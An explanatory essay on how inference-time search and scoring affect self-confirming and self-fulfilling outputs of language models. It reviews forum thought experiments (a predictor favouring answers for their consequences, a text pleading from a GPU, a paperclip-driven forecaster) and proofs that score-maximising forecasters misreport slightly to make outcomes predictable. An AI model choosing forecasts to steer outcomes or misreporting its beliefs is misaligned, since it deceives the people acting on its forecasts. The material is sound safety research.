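# How inference-time search affects self-confirming and self-referential outputs of language models

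## Weights, decoders and the kinds of self-reference

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns probabilities for what comes next. A separate procedure turns those probabilities into words. It can simply pick each word at random according to its probability, or it can generate hundreds of drafts, score them and return one. Researchers call this inference-time search when the procedure compares alternatives before choosing an output. "Inference" means using a model rather than training it, and the search does not change the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training).

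A debate on AI-safety forums raised the suspicion that this kind of search favours outputs that confirm themselves, such as a forecast that comes true because someone published it, or an answer that is chosen because the same model keeps repeating it. If this is true, two systems with identical weights could differ in how often they produce such outputs, and a developer could change the rate without retraining.

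### How weights give a text its probability

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The word "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

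The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; \cdots\; p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability. Every factor depends on all the tokens before it, so changing an early token changes every later factor. Together, the products form the base distribution, which gives each possible text a probability. The weights and the prompt determine this distribution before any search or temperature change.

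The base distribution does not determine which text the user receives. One could draw a text from it at random or look for the most probable text, called the mode. The mode is hard to find because choosing the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable text. The *Beam Search* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example with three letters and an end marker. Taking the most likely token each time yields A, B, C, end, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. Taking the second most likely token at the second step yields A, C, B, end, with a higher probability of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054. Checking every text would find the mode, but a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a length of ten already give 10<sup>40</sup> candidates.

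### Six decoders

A decoder is any procedure that turns the model's probabilities into an output. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes procedures that work token by token from programs that call the model many times and process the outputs. In its broad sense, "decoder" covers both.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token, appends it to the text, recomputes the probabilities and repeats until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. The same prompt always gives the same output. Jurafsky and Martin write that practitioners avoid greedy decoding with large models because the text is generic and repetitive. But Welleck and colleagues call it widely used and cite Google's report on its Gemini models.

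Temperature sampling divides the logits by a number called the temperature, converts them to probabilities, and draws the next token at random from the result. At temperature 1, the draws follow the base distribution. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy. At 100, all four words have a probability of 0.25. Lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately, which differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. Two methods often used with temperature remove the least likely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens up to a set total probability.

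Beam search keeps several unfinished texts at each step. With a beam of two, it starts from the two most likely first tokens, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the token probabilities to score each extension, and keeps the best two, then repeats. A beam of one is greedy decoding. A wider beam can keep both A-B and A-C in the textbook example, so it may find the more likely text that greedy decoding misses.

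Best-of-n draws n complete outputs from a model, rates each one with a scorer, and returns the one with the highest rating. It needs only the texts, not their probabilities, so anyone with ordinary access to the model can run it.

Majority vote also draws n complete outputs, but then extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. Researchers call this self-consistency. Two solutions that reach the same answer by different reasoning count as two votes for it. The method needs answers that a program can match, so it works better for arithmetic problems than for essays. A weighted version adds up scores from a separate model instead of counting votes.

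Tree search works on steps, such as a line of a proof or a sentence of reasoning. The model proposes several next steps from an unfinished solution, a scorer rates the results, and the procedure extends the promising branches and drops or postpones the others. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known variant, spreads its effort by keeping statistics on each branch. *LLM-Based Test Case Generation in DBMS through Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists the four phases that it cycles through:

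1. Selection: walk down from the root, at each fork taking the branch with the best balance of good past results and few past visits.
2. Expansion: at the end of that path, add one or more new steps.
3. Simulation: play the solution forward quickly from there and score where it ends up.
4. Backpropagation: pass the score back up the path, updating the statistics of every step on it.

The method became well known through the game Go, where the program AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. Welleck and colleagues point out that each simulation takes a lot of computation with a language model, and that most writing tasks have no final result as reliable as a win or a loss.

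### The scorer is a separate part

All of these procedures except plain sampling rank candidates, and an engineer can change the ranking method without changing the rest of the search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole survey on this split between the search mechanism and the evaluation signal. Two procedures with the same name can rank candidates differently, so a result about one need not hold for the other. Classical beam search ranks by the model's own probabilities. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) uses "beam search" to mean a search over reasoning steps ranked by a separate trained model. In that paper, the search raises a model with 3 billion parameters to about the accuracy of one with 32 billion on three sets of mathematics problems.

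The origin of the score matters most for questions about self-confirmation. A self-score comes from the model that generated the text. It can be the probability the model assigns to the text, the number of its other samples that agree, or its verdict when prompted for one. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) has a typical example of a prompted verdict. The model is prompted to rate its own unfinished solution as "sure", "likely" or "impossible", and the search converts the word into a number.

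An outside score comes from something other than the model generating the text, such as a person, a program that runs tests, or a reward model, which is trained to predict how people or tests would rate an output. Ordinary reward models rate the finished text, while a process reward model rates each step of a solution, so a tree search can abandon a bad partial solution early.

Welleck and colleagues give the reason to expect outside feedback to differ from a model's feedback on its own output. A compiler's error message can contain information that the generating model lacks, whereas the model's own feedback adds no such information. A self-score may still be useful, since checking an answer is often easier than producing it and a new prompt can add information. Outside feedback is also not necessarily accurate, since many reward models are themselves language models.

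Searches also commonly combine self-scores with outside scores. According to Wei and colleagues, several versions of Monte Carlo tree search give extra weight to steps that are probable under the base model. This self-score influences which branches the search visits, even when an outside score rates the results.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, show how much the choice of scorer can matter when everything else stays the same. They had five models attempt 100 programming tasks each, saved three candidate programs per attempt, and applied different selection rules to the same candidates. When the model that wrote the programs picked among them, 376 of 500 submissions were correct. When the rule was to pick the program that passed the most public example tests, 453 were correct.

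Most of that gap arose because the judging stage often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases recovers 61 submissions, which leaves 16 attributable to the tests being a better signal. The judge could also run the public examples, so its verdict was not purely a self-score. On mathematics, where no tests existed, Yang and colleagues found almost no difference between two kinds of self-score. Judging with the same fallback got 186 of 292 problems correct, and majority vote got 182.

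### Measuring the distance from the base distribution

Decoders differ in how far they pull outputs away from what the weights alone would produce. The usual measure is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a decoder that produces text $y$ with probability $q(y)$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)},$$

the average, over the decoder's outputs, of how much likelier the decoder made them, on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Zero means that the decoder changed nothing.

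In the four-word example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 moves the choice about 0.08 nats from the base distribution, lowering it to 0.1 moves it about 0.64, and greedy decoding, which always outputs "all", moves it log(1/0.44), or about 0.82. For whole texts chosen by best-of-n, the distance is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for the best of 1,024 drafts. The measure gives only the size of the shift, so a decoder that moves 2 nats towards correct answers gets the same figure as one that moves 2 nats towards confident repetition.

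### Three kinds of self-reference

People use "self-referential" loosely for three different things, and evidence about one often says little about the others.

One kind of output is self-referential in the strict sense, because it is about the model itself, its predictions or its future outputs. For example, a chatbot might answer "rarely" when a user asks how often it gets long division wrong. That answer may be true or false, but giving it doesn't change the error rate.

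Another kind of self-reference is a prediction that changes its own outcome, which it can do without mentioning the forecaster. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two examples in *Performative Prediction*. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. Researchers call such predictions performative, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the effect can make a forecast wrong as easily as it can make it self-fulfilling. A forecast is a fixed point if it is accurate once its own effect is counted. For example, a forecast of 4,000 cars on a road is a fixed point if announcing it brings exactly 4,000 cars, even if announcing 1,000 would have brought far more than 1,000.

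The remaining kind of self-reference is an answer that wins because the model's other outputs or scores agree with it. Majority vote and self-judging both select answers this way. Similarly, someone who asks a friend for the same directions ten times will probably hear the same route each time, and will learn something useful about how sure the friend is but nothing new about the roads. An output of this kind is self-confirming if the search selected it because of the agreement and not because of independent evidence. A prediction is also self-confirming if a search favours it because announcing it makes it true.

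The kinds of self-reference can overlap. A model that writes "my next answer will be yes" has written about itself, and the sentence may also make a "yes" more likely, because it becomes part of the context for the next answer.

### The question

With the weights fixed, does changing the decoder change how often such outputs appear?

Each token depends on the ones before it, so a text that opens by announcing an answer already shifts the probabilities of what follows, very possibly towards support for that answer. Plain sampling can therefore produce some self-confirming text without search, and the comparison needs a baseline above zero. To attribute such text to search, a study must find more of it under search than under sampling from the same weights. It also matters whether the increase depends on the amount of search or on the scorer. The result may also vary between models. Agarwal,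 Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared well-known strategies under identical conditions and found that the best one depended on model type, problem difficulty and compute budget.

Not everyone has the access needed to run the comparison. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* records the same removal for Claude Sonnet 5. Outsiders can still draw several answers from such models and choose among them by voting or ranking. To vary the temperature or search by likelihood, they need models that expose those controls, especially models whose weights they can download.

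Thought experiments and proofs address what search could do, or must do under stated assumptions. Experiments that vary the decoder or the scorer while holding the weights fixed test the effect of search directly. Tests of what models report about themselves, and evidence from training and deployment, are less direct, partly because developers can train a model on the results of search, which builds some of the effects of search into the weights.

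## Thought experiments about predictors that search

In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (August 2019), the AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes described how a system trained only to predict text might start choosing its predictions for their effects. The post is open brainstorming, with no experiment, and Byrnes corrected part of it after a commenter objected. The correction is the most useful part here because it depends on how the system picks its output.

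### Pyrite, hematite and the plea from a GPU

In one thought experiment, engineers use a future AI system to design a solar cell. They ask it to fill in the blank in "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ___", then give it journal articles about whatever material it named so that it can answer harder questions later. Byrnes calls this an interactive environment, meaning that what the system reads next depends on what it has just written. Ordinary language-model training was not interactive in this sense, because the documents came from a fixed collection, in an order that didn't depend on the model's guesses.

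The argument has four steps:

1. Predicting even one word well requires looking further ahead. After "I bought", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word after it.
2. A capable predictor might therefore consider several stories about what the whole text is and where it is heading, pick the one that hangs together best, and fill in the blank to match.
3. The system has learned from experience that articles about the named material will follow, so each story includes both an answer and the articles.
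4. Suppose that articles about pyrite tend to be confusing and implausible, while articles about hematite are clear. The hematite story hangs together better, so the system may answer "hematite" even if pyrite was its better guess about solar cells.

The system would then answer "hematite" because of articles that it receives only as a result of giving that answer. The system has no extra evidence about solar cells.

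Byrnes's other example needs no deliberate feedback. A system is completing the sentence "Today, the EU passed a law". One candidate continues with corn subsidies, and the other breaks off into a plea from something that says it is trapped in a GPU (the kind of chip that runs these models) and asks for the input 0, followed by a long row of zeros. The plea is very unlikely in a news story, but if the system's model of the world includes a person who reads it and complies, the zeros that follow are easy to predict.

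By the chain rule, a text's probability is the product of each word's probability given the words before it. The corn story loses some probability at nearly every word, because there are many ways to write about corn subsidies. The other text loses a lot of probability on the plea but almost none on the zeros that follow, so over a long enough stretch it can be the more probable of the two. Byrnes assumed for the example that long rows of zeros were common in the training data. He thought the effect would be most likely in the middle of a very confusing file, where no ordinary continuation is very probable.

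### Sampling instead of searching

The commenter interstice replied to Byrnes's post that the outcome of the pyrite story depends on how one chooses an output. Searching for the single most probable text favours hematite, as Byrnes said, but sampling from the model's distribution does not, because "pyrite" then appears with the probability the model assigns to that word alone.

The reason is that the probability of answering "pyrite" is the sum of the probabilities of every text that starts that way. Each particular article about pyrite may be improbable, since confusing prose can go in many directions. But given the answer "pyrite", the probabilities of all the possible articles add up to one, so their confusing style doesn't make the answer less probable. Byrnes restated the point by noting that any particular seven-digit number is improbable after the words "The following is a random number",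 even though the sentence isn't surprising.

This is the clearest version of the claim that search is responsible, because the weights and probabilities are the same in both cases. Sampling at temperature 1 produces "pyrite" with the probability the model assigns it, while a search for the mode can produce "hematite" every time.

Interstice also objected that training would not reward the behaviour. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, makes the training text more likely under the model. If the model predicts potato laws and the document is about corn laws, the update makes "corn" more likely. The plea from the GPU is a bad prediction where it occurs, so the update makes it less likely, even though the zeros that follow are easy to predict. Similarly, a confusing article about pyrite changes the weights that model the article, but not those that produced the word "pyrite"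 if that word was easy to predict.

Interstice had argued nearly the opposite some months earlier. *Predictors as Agents* imagines a powerful predictor whose forecasts affect its surroundings, so that any of several forecasts would come true if people heard it. Bob, a suspicious employee at an AI lab, asks the system what his colleague Alice will do. If it forecasts that Alice will denounce him, Bob spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, Bob makes peace, and she supports him. Both forecasts are fixed points, and the post claimed that the system would output whichever was simpler to predict.

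*Predictors as Agents* now opens with an update saying that the argument is wrong. Suppose the model gives one fixed point a probability of 70% and the other 30%. Its forecasts then bring about the two outcomes in those proportions, which training teaches it to match. The model may get better at predicting the details of each outcome, but nothing moves it towards the more predictable one. The split stays the same or drifts, probably towards the outcome that was already more likely.

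That retraction also depends on sampling. A decoder that always returned the more likely forecast would bring about the first outcome every time, and further training on the results would push that outcome's share from 70% towards 100%. It would dominate because its forecast started out more likely, and it might not be the easier outcome to predict.

### What survived the correction

Byrnes accepted the objection to the pyrite story and added a note calling the inference "illogical". A system that predicts an article about pyrite after the answer "pyrite", and predicts that such articles are confusing, cannot consistently lower the probability of "pyrite" because of that confusion. But Byrnes still thought that a system built on rules of thumb might make this inference. A process that rates the plausibility of a few specific continuations never adds up the probabilities of all the possible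 articles. It compares one confusing article with one clear article and rates the clear one higher. Beam search works in much the same way, using the model's own probabilities as the ratings.

A further note describes the mistake as a revision in the wrong direction. Suppose a system believes that x is likely and y is unlikely, then learns that x reliably causes y. It now has to revise one of these estimates. Here it should raise its estimate of y, because the answer causes the article and not the other way round, but it might lower its estimate of x instead. People do this too, for instance when they reject a premise because its consequences seem bizarre. Byrnes expected AI systems to revise the correct estimate more often than chance, though not always.

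Later in the discussion, Byrnes described two biases that such a system might have. The botched revision would favour answers followed by typical-looking text. A system that commits to the single most likely continuation would favour answers followed by unambiguous text. Suppose one answer could lead to any of 500 slightly different continuations and a rival answer leads to exactly one. The lone continuation can be the most probable individual text even if the 500 are more likely in total. Byrnes agreed that sampling at random from all the continuations would remove this second bias. Sampling would not fix a botched revision, because that error is already in the probabilities that the decoder receives.

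The search could happen in either of two places, and which one it is affects whether search or the weights are to blame. Byrnes mostly had in mind a search inside the predictor, as part of how it works out the next word. If a trained network does something like that, the preference for hematite is in the weights, and sampling will reproduce it. John Maxwell, whose earlier posts come up below, discussed this possibility for GPT models in 2020. If the search is instead a separate program that runs on top of the network, an engineer can switch it off.

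Interstice's point about training bears on the internal version. Byrnes answered that the behaviour could appear even if no one rewards it. Training rewards habits that help predict the next word, such as looking for patterns everywhere and guessing the wider context first, and those habits might combine badly in a situation that the training data never covered. Another commenter noted that looking ahead doesn't help a system that learns only next-token probabilities, given the text so far. It might help a system that fills in blanks anywhere in a text, but this commenter was still not convinced that training would encourage strategic behaviour.

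Byrnes returned to the question two years later in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), which argues that a learner trained on answers that are already fixed has no incentive to represent the downstream effects of its own processing. This weakens the case for the internal version, at least for ordinary pretraining on existing documents, but doesn't affect the case for the external decoder.

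### The Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019, the researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a forecasting machine so good that people act on its answers. An intern points out that many forecasts would come true if the machine announced them, so it must somehow choose between them. Other characters worry that it will steer the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, or that it will create opportunities for people who profit from unexpected events.

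*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (Nuño Sempere, 2020) collects cases in which forecasts changed outcomes. In the summer of 2014, one forecast put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 without further intervention. It helped to trigger the international response that kept the number far lower. A reader added an example in the opposite direction, in which traders' option prices moved towards the Black–Scholes formula after economists published it. Nobody in either case searched through possible forecasts for one that would confirm itself, so the examples support the story's premise about feedback but provide little evidence about decoders.

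In notes published two days after the story, Demski wrote that none of its characters was meant to be right, and that most learning algorithms do not choose between fixed points. They may never reach one, and their forecasts can cycle. He gave logical induction as an exception. This theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements finds fixed points by exhaustive search, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Demski later added that a system with an explicit search of this kind has to select which self-fulfilling prophecy to make true, even if it selects at random. Later work has given formal answers about when fixed points exist and whether a scoring rule rewards a forecaster for finding them.

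### Does the machine need to know about itself?

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, Maxwell (2019) thought that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, and compared machine-learning systems to Cartesian dualists, who hold that the mind is separate from the physical world. A system that receives data about itself looks for patterns in them as it would in any other data. It also cannot take its own forecast into account while making it, because the forecast does not exist yet.

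Maxwell contrasted this with a stock analyst who believes that the company Acme is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column will make investors sell, which would correct the price and make the column wrong. The analyst then looks for a different column that would still be true after people read it. If c is the column and w(c) is what happens once it appears, the analyst wants a fixed point, where w(c) = c. A plain predictor has no loop that feeds draft forecasts back in and revises them, so someone has to add one.

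Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of what could go wrong anyway, and the comments attacked the argument from several sides.

Evan Hubinger doubted that the machine would stay dualist, because training tends to favour simple networks, and a network that has to predict its own behaviour could save space by reusing its existing prediction machinery. Maxwell replied that a network does not automatically know about itself, just as people are not born knowing how brains work, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

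Lukas Finnveden argued that the answer depends on where the training data come from. If developers score the machine on events that happen after people hear its forecasts, training will favour versions that find self-fulfilling forecasts. Finnveden agreed that this would probably not happen with a fixed set of past data and frozen weights. Maxwell accepted the point about feedback but thought such training was closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, than to the design in the post.

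The winning entry came from a commenter called Bunthut. Suppose the machine has learned a crude theory about "the metal box on your desk", which is in fact the machine itself. According to the theory, the box always makes the self-fulfilling prophecy that leads to the most paperclips. A user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The machine infers that this depends on how well the user looks after them, which depends on the box's forecast. A low forecast would make the user give up on digital storage and buy paper, which would increase demand for paperclips. So the machine gives the lowest forecast that would come true, and by acting on the arbitrary theory it makes the theory accurate.

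Of these examples of self-confirming prediction, Vanessa Kosoy's is the hardest to attribute to search. When a machine predicts outcome A, A follows 99% of the time and outcome B 1%. When it predicts B, B always follows. The machine estimates how often each outcome occurs, as if its forecasts had no effect, and draws each forecast at random from that estimate. Because predictions of A sometimes produce B but predictions of B never produce A, the estimate gradually shifts towards B until the machine always predicts B and is always right.

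Kosoy's example uses plain sampling as its decoder, which was supposed to be the safe option. The drift comes from learning on outcomes that the machine has influenced, so freezing the estimate would stop the drift. Comparisons that hold the weights fixed therefore exclude this effect, but it could still occur if a company keeps retraining its model on the consequences of its forecasts.

### Revising the story until it fits

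Maxwell's own answer, in a follow-up that November, was that the problem comes from how the machine arrives at its forecast. The thought experiment has two identical machines, A and B. Machine A has no model of itself, but its data show that B's forecasts nearly always come true. A predicts the future by writing a story about it and revising the story to make it more plausible. An important person is about to ask B for a forecast and act on the answer.

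A story in which B makes no forecast is implausible, so A's revisions add one. Given B's record, it is also implausible that B would be wrong, so the revisions change B's forecast to match the ending. But the person acts on what B says, so a new forecast requires a new ending, which may require another forecast. The revisions stop when the forecast leads to the events it describes. A has then found a self-fulfilling prophecy without any representation of itself. If it copies B, the machine that is always right, it will give that prophecy as its own answer.

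While explaining this to Byrnes, Maxwell noticed that it might fail. Changing the forecast can fix one mismatch and create another, so the whole story gets no more plausible and the revisions stall. Maxwell still expected a good search to find the self-fulfilling stories, because they would be among the most plausible ones available. If that is right, the effect should grow with the amount of search, which an experiment could test.

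Maxwell then gave a version with beam search, in which the beam holds a million unfinished stories, each with a different answer from B. As the search extends them, the stories in which events contradict B become improbable and drop out. This leaves the stories where B's forecast came true, including some where it came true only because B made it. Byrnes accepted this argument.

In the same scene, plain sampling would write B's answer first and then what follows, so the later text could not remove the answer. B would probably still be right in most sampled stories, since the model's data suggest that B usually is. Unlike sampling, though, beam search favours answers that are easy to fulfil, because it keeps competing answers until it has generated some of the text that follows each one. In the pyrite story, too, search lets later text influence the choice of earlier text.

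The result also depends on the scorer, which the 2019 posts discuss only a little. In all of these examples, the search ranks stories by the predictor's own plausibility ratings, which are a self-score. If the engineers generated several candidate materials and ranked them by measured efficiency in a test cell, the readability of the articles would not affect the result.

The follow-up also describes ways to reach a fixed point without searching over stories. The operators might keep asking the same question, with each new forecast taking the previous one into account, until the answer stops changing. Or the machine might simulate a weaker copy of itself, which simulates an even weaker one, and so on, with each layer bringing the forecast closer to a fixed point.

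As a remedy, Maxwell suggested asking for forecasts on the assumption that people will ignore both them and any similar machine. The other proposal is a single sentence: "Choosing better inference algorithms could also be helpful." Interstice's advice to sample is one specific version of this.

### The homework problem

These thought experiments show that a search for plausible text can favour self-confirming answers if the later text depends on the answer and the search can compare answers by what follows them. They cannot show how often this happens, because whoever writes one chooses the imagined predictor's abilities and flaws, and a real model might meet those conditions constantly or almost never. Byrnes recognised this and set readers a "homework problem" of working out whether the effect occurs in language models built on the Transformer, the standard network design, and under exactly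 what conditions. Byrnes did not know the answer and asked readers to prove theirs experimentally.

Evan Murphy and a colleague (2022) made a partial attempt in *Steering Behaviour*. They gave models more than 1,000 prompts that asked for one of two options, labelled A and B, with equal probability. One option was harmless and the other was offensive or false. Three of four fine-tuned models from OpenAI's InstructGPT series leaned noticeably away from the label of the bad option, while the original GPT-3 models treated the labels almost equally. The fine-tuned models may have avoided a harmless letter because of what they would have to write after it. But because the prompt already contained the full text of both options, they may instead have learned to avoid a letter that stood next to offensive words. Murphy and the colleague concluded that the experiment could not distinguish between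 these explanations. They also did not change the decoder, so the result concerns the models' weights.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* proposes a different test, in which a system plays a repeated game against its own past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it by more on the next turn, so a system that ignores the consequences of its outputs should never cooperate. The proposal includes no results, and the test is difficult to apply to language models because someone has to tell the model its goal. If the prompt does this, a failure may only reflect the prompt's wording. A commenter added that a model might cooperate because it is imitating the kind of person who plans ahead, which would show little about the model's own tendencies.

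A footnote in *Steering Behaviour* describes a case closer to the plea from the GPU. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data. It is followed by ordinary English 9,999 times, and once by an odd string of symbols and then a long run of the letter "a". A model that simply predicts the next token should produce the odd string after "this" about once in 10,000 tries. If it does so much more often, it may be steering towards the run of "a", which is easy to predict.

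The same set-up would also separate the effect of search from that of the weights, though the footnote does not mention decoders. Sampling from a well-trained model should produce the strange string at its natural rate, but a search for the most probable long text could return it every time. If the best ordinary continuation has a probability of one quarter at each word, its total probability falls below 1 in 10,000 after seven words, while the run of "a"s loses almost no probability as it gets longer. Murphy and the colleague thought the test would be hard to run because someone would have to comb through an enormous training set for suitable strings. Training a small model on text written for the purpose would avoid that.

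One commenter on *Steering Behaviour* remarked that beam search would trivially make a model look ahead within a sentence, and found it hard to believe that this would make any real difference to safety. That seems fair when the decoder looks only a few words ahead and nobody acts on the text. The solar-cell example is different because the engineers use the system's answer to decide what to give it to read next.

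## Proofs about predictions that change their own outcome

The commenters on the Predict-O-Matic disagreed about whether a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would look for self-fulfilling forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues addressed this question mathematically in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They proved that a forecaster who picks the announcement with the best expected score will usually announce something slightly false, because doing so makes the outcome easier to predict.

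### Scores, fixed points and best-scoring reports

A scoring rule is a formula that rates a forecast once the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster gets ln p if the run happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Both scores are at most zero, and confident forecasts that turn out wrong score lowest. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, which means that announcing one's real belief gives a better expected score than announcing anything else. With its sign reversed, it is the loss that developers minimise when they train language models to predict text.

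The guarantee of honesty assumes that the announcement doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues drop that assumption and write f(p) for the probability of a run once the forecaster has announced p. The expected score is then

$$S(p) = f(p)\,\ln p + (1 - f(p))\,\ln(1-p).$$

The announcement is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which is their standard for an honest forecast. It is performatively optimal if no other announcement has a higher expected score.

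*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts the old debate over whether fixed points exist. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that at least one accurate forecast always exists if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

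### A newspaper and a bank

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, because the last term is zero at those values. The other figures below follow from the formula and the logarithmic score.

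Suppose the newspaper repeatedly announces the probability that its last forecast produced, as in the repeated questioning that Maxwell described. If it starts at 0.5, the probability of a run is 0.476. Announcing 0.476 lowers the probability to 0.446, and after ten rounds the forecast is about 0.12 and approaching 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, the forecast rises to 0.718, then 0.738, and after ten rounds it is 0.88 and approaching 0.9. The fixed point at 0.6 is unstable because a forecast slightly above or below it produces a probability even further from 0.6.

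Now suppose the AI compares all possible announcements by their expected score. The best announcement is about 0.973, which causes a run with probability 0.937.

| Announced probability of a run | Probability it causes | Expected score | Type of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 0.086 | −0.301 | best among low forecasts |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.325 | fixed point |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.673 | fixed point |
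| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.325 | fixed point |
| 0.973 | 0.937 | −0.252 | best overall |

Whether the bank survives can depend on how thorough the search is. A search that starts at 0.5 and makes only small improvements stops at 0.055, and the bank probably survives. A search that checks every announcement finds 0.973, and the bank probably fails. The thorough search selects the forecast of a run because readers' reactions can make a run more predictable than survival. An extreme forecast can raise the probability of a run to almost 0.95, but no forecast can lower it below about 0.08.

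A commenter on a related forum post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, objected to calling every fixed point a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a correct forecast that the sun will rise does not cause the sunrise. The person who replied agreed that the term should perhaps require at least two possible fixed points, as in the bank example, and added that a situation with only one is probably safer.

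### Why the best-scoring report is usually false

The reason is easiest to see with squared error, another common way to score forecasts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected squared error into two parts:

$$(p - f)^2 + f(1-f).$$

The first part measures how far the forecast is from the truth. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest when f is one half. If the forecast has no influence on the outcome, the second part is fixed and the forecaster can improve only by being accurate. If it does, the forecaster can also improve by making the outcome more certain.

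The logarithmic score also splits into inaccuracy and unpredictability, with inaccuracy measured by the KL divergence between the true and announced probabilities. In the bank example, moving from 0.9 to 0.973 adds about 0.018 nats of inaccuracy and removes about 0.091 nats of unpredictability.

Near a fixed point, a forecaster almost always gains by misreporting slightly. The loss of accuracy grows with the square of the distance from the truth, while the change in the outcome grows in proportion to the distance, so the second effect is larger for a small enough misreport. The exceptions are points where the announcement has no influence on the outcome, or where a small change in the outcome doesn't affect how predictable it is.

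Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no best-scoring report is also a fixed point, so these exceptions are very rare. The theorem does not cover forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If announcing that a run was certain made it certain, the forecast would be true and get a perfect score. Maxwell's beam of stories is closer to this case, because each story states what happens without giving probabilities.

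How far the best-scoring report is from the truth depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. With two outcomes and squared error, if moving the forecast by ten percentage points moves the outcome's probability by at most two, the best-scoring report is at most ten points from the truth. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated five outcomes with randomly generated linear responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the announced and actual probabilities was 0.10.

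When there are only two outcomes, for any limit on the forecaster's influence, some strictly proper scoring rule brings the best-scoring report as close to the truth as one likes. But such a rule has to reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, like paying an expert millions of dollars near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, as in most questions people ask a language model, no proper rule can do this, and the error is at least proportional to the forecaster's influence.

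Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the second part of the score. Whoever pays the forecaster observes several outcomes after the same forecast, estimates how unpredictable they were, and subtracts that estimate from the score. The three fixed points in the bank example would then score equally well, and better than any other report. The method needs repeated outcomes, which are easier to collect for road traffic than for the collapse of a particular bank.

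### Procedures that hold the outcome still

Several learning procedures settle on fixed points without a special scoring rule. In repeated risk minimisation, the forecaster picks the announcement that would have scored best on the outcomes caused by the last one. With a strictly proper score, this is the honest updating that led from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 0.7 to 0.9. Repeated gradient descent takes only a small step in the same direction. With either procedure, the forecasts may never settle if the outcome responds too strongly to changes in the forecast near the fixed point.

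No-regret learning compares a forecaster's record with the best forecasts for the outcomes that occurred, ignoring that other forecasts would have caused different outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that the average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average forecasting error does. Even then, the forecaster may keep switching between fixed points forever.

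Other procedures find the best-scoring report instead. One is to announce forecasts at random, learn the average score that follows each one, then always pick the forecast with the highest average. Policy gradients, a reinforcement-learning method, have the same effect. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways an AI system could come to make such forecasts, the first of which is a model that searches over predictions and chooses by expected score.

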